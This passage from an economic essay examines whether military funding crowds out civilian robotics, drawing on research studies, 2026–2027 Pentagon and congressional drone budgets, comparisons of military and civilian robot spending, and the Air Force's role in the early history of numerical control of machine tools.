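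The supply of engineers can grow a great deal over decades. Van Reenen's *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (2022) reports that the United States had 5.3 researchers per 1,000 employees in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017, while South Korea went from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, the economist Paul Romer argues that the American government subsidised companies' demand for engineers without asking whether universities could train enough of them. A state could avoid much of the crowding out by paying for more engineering places several years before it expanded its robot programmes, but it can't wait that long if it fears a war soon.

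### Goolsbee on scientists' pay

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998), which compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a regular American household survey. Their pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research. The rise was especially large for people in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers.

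*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a 1999 Forbes ASAP column about the study, gives the period as 1968 to 1994. It reports that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also benefited, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. A booming economy should have raised pay in those fields too, so defence money is a more plausible cause, though demand for particular skills could also have changed for other reasons, such as the growth of electronics.

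Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. If an estimate is 50% too high, a programme that appears to produce $150 million of additional research produces $100 million. On that range, about a quarter to a third of the apparent benefit is higher pay. Forbes ASAP reports his finding as showing that most of the money went into salaries, which is hard to reconcile with that range.

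The same pay rise harms civilian companies. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that receives no federal money but has to pay its electrical engineers more because defence contractors want them too. A warehouse robot maker would be in the same position. Goolsbee accepts that higher pay eventually attracts more people into science, but considers it a roundabout way to recruit them.

His study shows that pay rose, as the theory of crowding out predicts. It doesn't track whether individual engineers left civilian jobs, or identify products that companies abandoned because staff had become too expensive. Companies might also have responded to higher pay by spending more on research, especially if defence work had given them new ideas to develop.

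### Evidence that defence research draws in private money

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) test whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government pays for more. They use data on individual companies in France and on industries across OECD countries. The international data cover 23 years in which defence spending varied widely between countries and industries. In an earlier VoxEU article, they wrote that critics and supporters of defence research had until then relied mostly on anecdotes.

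Simply comparing industries that receive more and less public research money would be misleading. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, where private research would have risen anyway. They may also rescue declining industries, which would make public money look harmful. Moretti and colleagues therefore use a statistical method called instrumental variables. They predict each industry's defence research money from changes in the country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual dependence on it. Wars and foreign policy largely determine the total, so an industry's own prospects should have little effect on the prediction. When a country rearms, the predicted increase is much larger for aerospace than for food processing, and the researchers test whether private research then grows faster in aerospace too.

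They find that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%, an effect economists call crowding in. Employment of researchers also rises, so the extra spending doesn't go only to higher pay.

The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $2 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $100 million to $120 million of private money. If the government spends $2 billion and companies $1 billion, an extra $200 million would bring in only $50 million to $60 million. A government should therefore expect less private money per public dollar in fields where it already pays for most of the research.

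Public money might have this effect for several reasons. Companies can use a government-funded laboratory or test site for other projects, and engineers may learn things that make further research worthwhile. Howell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that a defence research contract carries an implicit promise that the government may later buy the product, often without competition, so companies invest their own money to be ready for that order.

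Goolsbee's findings and those of Moretti and colleagues could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Van Reenen, who worked on the second study, explains that research on companies or industries can miss a pay rise that affects everyone. Researchers usually remove changes that affect all companies in the same year, so that they don't mistake a general boom for the effect of a policy. If defence money raises the pay of all electrical engineers by 5%, that adjustment also removes the increase.

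Comparisons between industries can also make a transfer of engineers look like growth. Suppose aerospace companies and toy makers each employ 100 researchers. Defence money arrives, and aerospace hires ten people from the toy makers, leaving aerospace with 110 and the toy makers with 90. A comparison shows aerospace 20 ahead, although the total is still 200. Crowding in within aerospace can therefore occur alongside the loss that Melman described. This possibility doesn't refute Moretti and colleagues' result, but it weakens the result as a reply to critics who worry about other industries.

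### Open and narrow calls for ideas

The effect of military funding may depend on how the military asks for new technology. Howell and colleagues studied a US Air Force programme that gives research awards to small businesses. In the programme's conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for very specific things, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need.

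The two kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same selection process, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the score needed to win. A company just above that score is likely to be very similar to one just below it, so if the winners then do much better, the award is probably the cause. Howell and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

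In the table, the averages follow from the percentages that Howell and colleagues report.

| What the company later obtained | Average for applicants | Increase from an open award | Increase from a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Defense Department contract outside the programme | 17% | 11.4 percentage points | None |
| Venture capital | 7% | 12 percentage points | None |
| A patent | 11% | 8.9 percentage points | None |
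| A highly original patent | 4% | 7 percentage points | None |

Open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine. Conventional awards did increase a company's chance of winning more awards from the same kind of programme. Officials worry about companies that depend on such awards and sell little to civilians or the armed forces.

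The wording of the request seems to matter in its own right, although open competitions may also have attracted better companies. Their applicants were more often in places such as Silicon Valley and more likely to have venture capital already. But the benefits did not depend on the youngest or smallest companies, and companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions also gained from open awards. Among conventional competitions, winning increased patenting where the request was less specific.

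The result partly supports both critics and defenders of military research. A narrow request can tie a company to a problem that only the Air Force has, much as Kaldor feared. An open request lets a company adapt something it is already developing for civilian customers, so the military work takes less away from the civilian product. In robotics, a narrow request might be for a machine that reloads one model of gun, and an open one for any robot hand that could be useful at an air base.

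The awards are too small to show what happens when an army hires on a large scale. At $200,000 a year per engineer, $50,000 pays for three months of one person's time, which would hardly affect the labour market. Most of the benefit probably comes from showing investors that a huge customer is interested. The venture capital that a winner raises might otherwise have gone to another start-up, so the country doesn't necessarily gain when the winner does.

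Even an increase in private investment can divert engineers from other work. Anduril, a company that makes drones and other military technology, won its first US government contract, an open award, in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build drone combat aircraft. The Air Force can reasonably count this as a success in attracting a new supplier, but Melman would have asked what Anduril's engineers would otherwise have built.

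Current US policy aims partly to move engineers into military work. Phenomenal World quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that procurement reform should help innovative companies "focus their talents and their technologies on our toughest national security problems." The size of military robot budgets will affect how many engineers make that move.

### Research funding in Estonia after 2014

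A war can also change what civilian researchers study. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, looked for such a change in Estonia, which borders Russia, after fighting began in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2014. They analysed 17,952 records of funded research projects from 2000 to 2019, covering national, European and private funding but not secret defence research.

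Gao and Ding wanted to detect relevant projects even if their descriptions never mentioned war. They collected 5,449 abstracts of research related to war or crises and matched them with 5,449 other abstracts from the same fields and years. A computer program compared the words in the two groups, then scored each Estonian project by how much more closely its description resembled the first group than the second. Each project received separate scores for explicit discussion of war, for dual-use technology and for eight fields such as engineering and medicine. Gao and Ding then tested whether the yearly average scores changed direction in 2014.

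Language about dual-use technology became more common relative to its earlier trend, but explicit language about war did not. The share of projects with dual-use scores that would have put them in the top tenth before 2014 grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster after 2014, which adds up to about three points by 2019. When Gao and Ding gave more weight to better-funded projects, the dual-use score rose at once in 2014 instead of gradually, which suggests that large projects changed first.

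Average scores rose in computer science, energy and engineering, and fell in materials and life sciences. Older trends may explain much of this difference, even though it looks like the redirection that critics fear. None of the fields whose averages rose shows a statistically clear acceleration after 2014.

The changes in language could have other causes. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also began in 2014, and it funded work on digital technology and energy for reasons unrelated to Donbas. Researchers may have described the same work differently to appeal to funders. Gao and Ding interpret the pattern as a real change in research priorities, but they acknowledge that their method finds an association and cannot show that the war caused it. The study does not test whether public money displaced private research.

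### Why averages reveal little about robots

None of these studies measures robotics separately. Industry statistics usually group factory arms with machinery and drones with aircraft, alongside products that have little in common with robots. Defence research might draw private money into aircraft engines while taking engineers away from robot makers, and an average over both could still show a sizeable increase in private spending.

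Robotics engineers also have different skills. Someone who designs radio links that resist jamming may not be able to build a better robot hand, so military projects might hire thousands of drone specialists with little harm to household robotics. Hiring a few dozen of the best manipulation researchers could do much more harm. A wage survey that counts all of them as mechanical or electrical engineers would not show the difference.

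Spending totals are an even poorer guide to the direction of research. Suppose a government puts another $100 million into military drones, and robot companies respond by increasing their own research spending from $200 million to $250 million. That increase would look like strong crowding in even if the companies had also moved $60 million from warehouse robots to drones, so that civilian research fell. Patent counts and venture capital totals have the same problem, since a patent on a targeting system counts as much as one on a surgical tool. Gao and Ding try to measure direction, but they rely on the wording of project descriptions, which is only indirect evidence of what engineers build.

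Most of the evidence also comes from a time when people did nearly all engineering work. If AI can take over more robot design and programming, the amount of engineering a country can do will depend less on how many people it has trained, and military projects will have less need to take staff from civilian ones. Physical testing may still require scarce specialists.

Job records would provide a more direct test. Researchers could identify robotics companies that narrowly won or lost large defence contracts, then trace where the engineers they hired came from. If most came from civilian robot makers that could not replace them, Melman's argument would apply to robotics. If most came from universities, other defence companies or unrelated industries, the harm to civilian robotics would be much smaller.

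## What armies, companies and investors spend on robots

The number of engineers the Pentagon can draw into military robotics depends on how much money Congress gives it. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for one drone programme, more than three times what the world's factories spend on industrial robots in a year. By 8 December 2026, more than two months into that fiscal year, Congress had not passed the main defence spending bill, and the committees' drafts gave the programme a small fraction of the request.

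### Replicator and the 2026 request

The Pentagon announced Replicator, its first attempt to buy cheap drones in bulk, in August 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the programme aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. A second part of the programme, begun in September 2024, covered defences against small drones.

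Replicator was meant to offset China's larger forces, but it had neither a permanent home in the Pentagon nor consistent funding. By 2025 members of Congress were criticising its slow progress, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). Inkstick quotes the Congressional Research Service as finding little public information about the programme's total cost, or about what other programmes might lose to pay for it. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

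DAWG is only part of what the Pentagon spends on robots. In June 2025, officials presenting the 2026 budget request gave a separate total for autonomy for the first time, $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $0.7 billion for underwater ones and $1.2 billion for software that connects different machines. Ground vehicles got $210 million, less than 2% of the total. The request is therefore some evidence that the Pentagon values drones highly, but almost none that it values other robots.

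### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The 2027 request would have raised that to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Total American spending on drones would have grown by a much smaller factor, because the army, navy and air force already had drone programmes. The $54.6 billion is about four times the $13.4 billion requested for all autonomy in 2026.

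Even that comparison makes the request look larger than it was, because only $1 billion was in the base budget, which Congress renews every year. The other $53.6 billion was to come from a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget legislation that the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon planned to spread the $53.6 billion over five years, or about $10.7 billion a year. Harrison thought Congress could provide $10 billion in the first year without really changing the plan.

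The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, gave several reasons for using reconciliation: officials would have more time to commit the money, much of the spending was a one-time increase, and drone technology was changing too quickly for ordinary budgeting. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. Drone makers would probably agree with the committee, because they need steady orders before they build factories.

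The whole $54.6 billion was labelled research and development, but not all of it would have paid for research. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces, told reporters that research money can also buy equipment, though usually not large quantities of a single item. Some of DAWG's research money could therefore buy weapons that already work. DAWG concentrates on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance buys small first-person-view ones, according to a hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

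CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* finds that about $103 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request was for next-generation technology and autonomy, a category that includes AI and defences against drones. The Pentagon's budget documents give few details of how it would spend this money, so outsiders cannot tell how much would have gone to robots.

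The same request included $113 billion for the defence industrial base, more than for technology and autonomy, which supports the idea that states see industrial capacity as hard power. But over $48 billion of the $113 billion was for critical minerals, and CSIS gives no figure for factory robots.

### What Congress has offered

None of the defence committees that had released bills by August 2026 included any of the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). A House Appropriations Committee summary lists $1 billion for DAWG, the same as the base request, and $1.4 billion for a task force that defends against small drones.

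The Senate's draft, which followed in November, provides more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion base request, DAWG would receive $4 billion, almost 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon asked for.

Senators cut other parts of the reconciliation request less. They moved nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary budget, including $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion the Pentagon had sought through reconciliation for the Golden Dome missile defence system. Golden Dome thus kept about 55% of its reconciliation money, while DAWG kept about 6%. If Harrison is right that DAWG's money was for five years, it would be fairer to say DAWG kept 28% of one year's share, which is still a much deeper cut than Golden Dome's.

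Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a political explanation. He said programmes like DAWG employ few voters, so members of Congress are more likely to protect existing production lines in their states. This counts against the view that armies will be the strongest buyers of robots. Rivalry with China may persuade a defence ministry to value drones highly, but the legislators who fund it also answer to voters who build fighter jets.

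The House committee's bill also provides far less for industrial capacity than the Pentagon requested. Through reconciliation, the Pentagon had asked for $40.6 billion to strengthen its suppliers, $30 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act and $20 billion for loans to manufacturers. The bill gives these three programmes a little over $2.9 billion in total.

The reconciliation bill has almost no chance of passing. In July, the House passed a budget plan that allowed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the Senate put off its vote on a similar plan. Forecast International expected the $60 billion to go mainly to replacing munitions and other needs from the war with Iran. It also reported that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, then said that Congress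 was out of time for reconciliation and that the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The committees had been working with about $1.1 trillion, so even their smaller sums for drones may shrink.

The Pentagon could still pay for drones by cutting something else. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in June that the department might have to give up some expensive weapons to afford cheap autonomous ones. The Pentagon also has money left from a 2025 reconciliation law, which provided about $157 billion for defence that officials can commit until 2029.

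### Stopgap money in December 2026

A continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December. On 8 December, Republican leaders of the House Appropriations Committee released a replacement. It would fund military construction for the full year but does not include the main defence bill, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The proposed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend stopgap funding for everything else to 19 March 2027.

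For a growing programme, the stopgap matters more than the arguments over the final total. CSIS explains that under a continuing resolution the Pentagon can't start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress makes an exception. If DAWG simply continued at its 2026 rate, it could spend about $105 million between 1 October and 19 March:

$225.9 million × 170 days ÷ 365 days = $105 million

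That is 0.2% of the $54.6 billion request. Such delays are also normal. The Pentagon has started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a continuing resolution or a government shutdown.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to buy and use drones. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some of the powers of a separate armed service. The command could give drones the permanent organisation that Replicator lacked, and officers whose careers depend on defending the drone budget.

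On 30 November, the team setting up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command set a series of deadlines in a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team is to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

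Creating a new combatant command requires a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision for one in its defence policy bill (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the command depends on the committee's version becoming law (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In July, Democrats blocked the bill from reaching the Senate floor. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate some of his existing powers if Congress does not act.

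Besides its powers, however, the command needs money to buy drones. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that its start-up money was supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill. A policy bill would not fill the funding gap either, because it can authorise spending but doesn't provide the money.

### China's funds and factories

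China publishes no total for military robots, so any figure for its army's purchases is a guess. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, about 1.4% of its total request. SIPRI estimated China's military spending at $314 billion in 2024. If China spent the same share on robots, that would be about $4.4 billion, though the true figure could easily be twice or half as much.

The best-known Chinese figures concern industrial policy. In March 2025 the government's planning agency announced a fund to draw about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) into robotics, AI and other new technologies. The fund is meant to run for 20 years, so it would average about $7 billion a year if all the money arrived. Much of the money would come from local governments and private investors, and only part of it would go to robotics.

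Provincial figures can be even more misleading. In 2015 Guangdong, a manufacturing province in southern China, announced a three-year plan to replace workers with robots, and news reports put its cost at 943 billion yuan, or about $150 billion. That number was a target for all investment in modernising the province's factories, including what companies spent on their own equipment. At the prices of the time, $150 billion would have bought several times as many robots as the world installed in those three years.

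Actual government purchases of the newest robots are tiny by comparison. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Chinese state bodies bought 214 million yuan (about $30 million) of humanoids and related technology in 2024, 45 times the 4.7 million yuan they bought in 2023. China's strength in robots is much clearer in its factories, which mostly belong to companies that expect to profit from automation.

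### Ukraine and the rest of Europe

Ukraine's figures are the closest thing to a record of what an army at war buys. In March 2025 its Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias (roughly $2.6 billion), or just under $600 per drone. The plan would cost about nine times as much as the 25,000 ground robots Ukraine was contracting in 2026.

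Ukraine's total spending on drones is higher, since the plan leaves out long-range strike drones, reconnaissance aircraft and uncrewed boats. Military units, charities and allied governments also buy drones directly. Britain, for example, set aside £350 million in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 100,000 drones. Adding gifts to Ukraine's own purchases can count some drones twice, because allies sometimes pay Ukrainian factories for drones that already appear in Ukrainian production figures.

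Other European governments have mostly announced plans that cover several years. In 2025 Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament, and Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said his country would spend €10 billion on drones in the coming years. If Britain spends its money over four years and Germany over five, Britain will spend about $1.3 billion a year and Germany about $2.3 billion. The European Union has also created a €150 billion programme of defence loans. Governments can use the loans to buy drones, but also missiles and artillery, so counting the whole sum would seriously overstate spending on robots.

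### Civilian sales and company programmes

The main civilian markets with usable totals are industrial robots ($16.7 billion a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics), warehouse robots ($10 billion to $15 billion), and robots that clean floors and mow lawns (about $10 billion). Together they come to about $40 billion. Humanoids add little. The 7,000 or so full-size models sold in 2025 would have cost buyers $1.4 billion in total at $200,000 each, or about $100 million at $14,000 each, the average Deloitte gives for the low end of industrial models in 2026.

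The $40 billion understates civilian spending. It leaves out the grippers, safety fences and installation that a factory pays for when it buys a robot arm, which together can cost more than the arm. It also leaves out surgical robots. Intuitive Surgical, the largest maker, had revenue of $8.4 billion in 2024, though much of this came from instruments and maintenance. Robots that companies build for their own use may not appear in sales figures either. Amazon, which makes many of its own warehouse robots, announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot.

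Large companies' announcements, like governments', can make spending on robots look larger than it is. In August 2025 the car maker Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, announced $26 billion of American investment, including a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year, but most of the money was for cars and steel. A few months later SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to pay almost $5.4 billion for the robot business of the Swiss engineering company ABB. The sale changed who owned the factories but added no robots or engineers.

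The largest sums go to self-driving cars, which are robots under the broad definition. Waymo, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, raised $16 billion in February 2026. That is more than the Pentagon's entire autonomy request for fiscal 2026, but it is meant to last several years, and some of it will go toward buying and running taxis.

### Why totals for defence start-ups differ

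Estimates of venture funding for defence companies can differ several-fold for the same year, mainly because most of these companies also have civilian customers. Suppose that four start-ups raise money in one year:

| Start-up | Money raised | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-drone maker | $1 billion | Armies only |
| Satellite company | $3 billion | Armies and telephone companies |
| Data-software company | $2 billion | Armies, police and banks |
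| Battery maker | $4 billion | Car makers, plus one small army contract |

A tracker that counts only companies with no civilian customers reports $1 billion of investment. One that includes any company with substantial military sales reports $6 billion, and one that includes every company with a defence contract reports $10 billion. Each total is defensible, but only the start-up counted in the $1 billion total makes robots.

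Trackers also disagree about what to count as investment. Some include loans, or sales of shares by early employees, even though those sales give the company no new money. Others count only new shares bought by venture funds. Trackers may record a deal in the year the company announced it or the year the money arrived.

A few huge deals make it matter more how investment trackers classify companies. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, so a tracker that classed it as a software company would leave out more money than most defence start-ups ever raise. Anduril makes missiles, surveillance towers and headsets for soldiers as well as drones, so counting the whole sum under defence or robotics wouldn't show how much went into robots.

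Venture totals are a poor measure of the military share of robotics. They can show that investors have become more interested in defence if they come from one tracker that uses the same rules each year.

### A comparison of the totals

The next table compares the main figures. The amounts for Ukraine's ground robots and for humanoids are estimates based on quantities and prices.

| Who pays | Period | Kind of money | What it covers | Amount |
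|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Fiscal 2026 | Request for research and procurement | Drones, ground robots and shared software | $13.4 billion |
| Pentagon | Fiscal 2027, with spending over about five years | Request for research money | DAWG | $54.6 billion |
| US Congress | Fiscal 2027 | House committee's draft appropriation | DAWG | $1 billion |
| US Congress | Fiscal 2027 | Senate committee's draft appropriation | Drones and defences against them | $6.2 billion |
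| Ukraine | 2025 | Planned procurement | First-person-view drones | $2.6 billion |
| Ukraine | 2026 | Procurement contracts | Ground robots | $0.3 billion |
| Germany | Several years from 2025 | Announced plan | Drones | €10 billion |
| Britain | Current parliament | Announced plan | Autonomous systems | £4 billion |
| Factories worldwide | One year | Factory purchases | Industrial robots | $16.7 billion |
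| Warehouse operators worldwide | One year | Purchases | Warehouse robots | $10–15 billion |
| Households and businesses worldwide | One year | Purchases | Robots that clean floors and mow lawns | About $10 billion |
| Humanoid buyers worldwide | 2025 | Purchases | About 7,000 full-size humanoids | $0.1–1.4 billion |
| Waymo's investors | February 2026 | Private investment | Self-driving taxis | $16 billion |

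Only some of these rows can be added together, because the DAWG request overlaps with the bills that would replace it, and Waymo's money is investment rather than sales. Adding the Pentagon's $13.4 billion, Ukraine's $2.9 billion and one year's share of the German and British plans gives a reasonable military total of about $20 billion for one year.

That total leaves out Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and many other countries. If every armed force in the world spent 1.4% of its budget on robots, as the Pentagon planned to, together they would spend about $40 billion. But governments may spend less than they have requested or announced.

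### The military share with and without drones

Civilian spending on robots also includes drones. If civilians bought 14 million of the 16 million drones made in 2025, at an assumed average price of $700, they spent about $10 billion on them, which brings the civilian total to $50 billion.

With drones included, armies account for $20 billion of the $70 billion spent on robots, or 29%, about 11 times their 2.5% share of world output. With the higher military estimate of $40 billion, the total rises to $90 billion, the military share to 44% and the ratio to about 18.

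Better data would change these numbers but probably not the conclusion. Civilians would have to spend $780 billion a year on robots, more than 15 times the estimate here, for the military share to fall to 2.5%. If armies spent only half of the $20 billion, civilians would still have to spend $390 billion. The estimated military share is high even for an advanced technology, and far above the US government's share of the microelectronics market in 1990.

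Without drones, the result reverses, and the military share of spending is 1.3%, about half of its share of output. The Pentagon requested $210 million for ground vehicles, and Ukraine was contracting about $285 million worth of ground robots. Replacing Russia's reported losses of ground robots would add roughly $40 million a year at Ukrainian prices. These total a little over $0.5 billion, compared with $40 billion of civilian spending.

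This second result is much less certain because the known military sums are small. If China and other countries spent another $0.5 billion on ground robots, the military share would reach 2.5%, which is exactly proportionate. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that armies are not yet dominant buyers of robots that move on the ground or handle objects.

Counting factory robots as hard power could raise the military share again, but Chinese companies buy most of their industrial robots to make cars, electronics and other ordinary goods. Counting every industrial robot that China installs would move roughly $10 billion from civilian to military spending and raise the military share, including drones, from 29% to 43%, which is far too high.

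These ratios don't show whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Ukraine's $2.6 billion for attack drones could buy many surgical robots, but the country's hospitals also depend on its survival.

### The military share of research

Research spending is harder to compare because few buyers or makers publish what they spend on developing robots. The United States has the best data. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimated all American research and development at about $940 billion in 2023, and about $89 billion of the Pentagon's research budget meets the statistical definition of research and development. That is roughly a tenth of the total, so the military share of robotics research would be disproportionate if it were higher than that.

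The Pentagon's $13.4 billion for autonomy covers both research and procurement. If a third of it, or $4.5 billion, was for research, civilian robotics research in the United States would have to exceed $40 billion a year to bring the military share below a tenth. The whole world spends about that much on industrial, warehouse, cleaning and mowing robots, and companies can put only part of their revenue into research. So the military share of research is probably disproportionate too when drones are included.

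Self-driving cars make this less certain. If only a tenth of the Pentagon's money was for research, civilian spending would need to be just $12 billion a year, and a few companies the size of Waymo might spend that much.

Without drones, the military share of research is almost certainly small. Even if the Pentagon had spent its entire $210 million for ground vehicles on research, the military share would be below a tenth as long as civilian research came to at least $1.9 billion. Three American companies that develop general-purpose robots or the AI to control them raised about $3 billion in five months. Figure announced more than $1 billion in September 2025, Physical Intelligence $600 million in November and Skild AI $1.4 billion in January 2026. If they spend this over two years, that will come to about $1.5 billion a year, not counting anything spent by Amazon, Tesla or Boston Dynamics.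 Some Pentagon research on robot hands and walking machines is probably paid for from other accounts, such as grants to universities, but it would have to be several times the ground-vehicle budget to change this conclusion.

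## How military sponsorship shaped earlier machines

Even a small military share of robotics research could matter a great deal if it changes the kind of machine engineers build. A military sponsor might only produce a machine sooner that civilians would have wanted anyway, or it might produce one that suits nobody else. The histories of automatic machine tools and mobile robots include examples of both.

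### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools cut metal into shape, and factories need them to make almost every other machine. Traditionally, a skilled machinist guided the cutter with handles and levers and judged the cut by sight, sound and touch. A factory that made one part in huge numbers could build a special machine for it. But most machine tools made small batches of many different parts, so an automatic machine tool had to switch easily between jobs.

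According to *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979), General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller companies developed the first workable method of automating machine tools, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part in the usual way while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape made the machine repeat those movements and cut identical parts. The method still relied on the machinist's skill, but only to make the first part.

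Numerical control, the rival method, starts from a drawing. A programmer describes the part mathematically, works out the cutter's path and turns it into coded instructions. A control unit reads the code and sends electrical signals to the machine's motors. If each signal moves the metal 0.01 mm, then to cut a straight line that runs 30 mm across and 40 mm up, the unit sends 3,000 signals to one motor and 4,000 to another over the same period.

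Curves are harder, because the machine has to approximate them with short straight lines:

longest line = √(8 × radius × permitted error)

For a curve with a radius of 100 mm and a permitted error of 0.01 mm, each line can be about 2.8 mm long, so a quarter circle takes 56 lines. An aircraft wing panel curves in several directions, and the machine may have to move the cutter along three axes while tilting it about two more. Cutting one can take thousands of instructions, so the method came to depend on computers.

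The two methods suit different work. Suppose a part takes two hours by hand and one hour on an automatic machine. Recording the first part takes four hours, while programming takes 30. The total hours, for these invented figures, are:

| Method | 20 parts | 200 parts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 400 |
| Record-playback | 23 | 203 |
| Numerical control | 50 | 230 |

A small workshop with an order for 20 parts would choose record-playback over numerical control. For 200 parts, the difference is only 13%. But record-playback can copy only a movement that somebody has already made, and nobody can smoothly turn five handles at once.

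### The Air Force as customer

John Parsons, whose Michigan company made helicopter rotor blades, persuaded the US Air Force to pay for numerical control in 1949. He hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do most of the research, and its engineers demonstrated a working machine in 1952. The Air Force was interested because its new high-speed aircraft needed wing sections and metal skins of varying thickness that were difficult and expensive to machine.

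Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. Research alone did little to persuade industry. MIT offered its results free to all interested companies in 1953, according to *A Survey of SPS* (1976), but by then only one toolmaker, Giddings & Lewis, had invested its own money.

A large order had much more effect. In 1955 the Air Force, which had planned to stockpile machine tools that traced a template, decided to buy numerically controlled ones instead. It put 105 of them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use and maintain them (Noble, *Forces of Production*, 2011; first published 1984). Toolmakers' research spending rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

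Because the government was paying, toolmakers competed on performance and had little reason to make a cheaper machine. The Air Force also wanted to be able to move production between factories in a war, which required a common standard. The first four control systems were incompatible, so the aircraft industry settled on a system close to MIT's design, with a complicated computing unit beside every machine. Noble considers this perhaps the most complex and expensive approach then available. The industry panel that chose it thought it would be cheaper for a company with only a few machines.

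The software followed the same pattern. MIT's Douglas Ross designed APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a programming language that could describe complex shapes and control five axes at once, but it needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but their managers adopted APT because they wanted Air Force contracts. Noble thinks this held back simpler languages for a decade. APT was also less open than MIT's earlier work. MIT refused to send its course notes to the electronics company Ferranti, and shared later results only with companies that had joined the project.

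The first numerically controlled tools were unreliable, and in 1959 they stood idle about 80% of the time. Contractors could pass the cost of these failures on to the government, but small workshops could not. In 1971, 95% of the industry's smaller businesses owned no numerically controlled tools. A federal programme offered them loans for up to 85% of the price, but made only 66 loans in three years. The price of the machine was evidently not the only obstacle, since a small workshop would also have had to pay for programming, computer time and repairs.

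### Noble's argument and the replies

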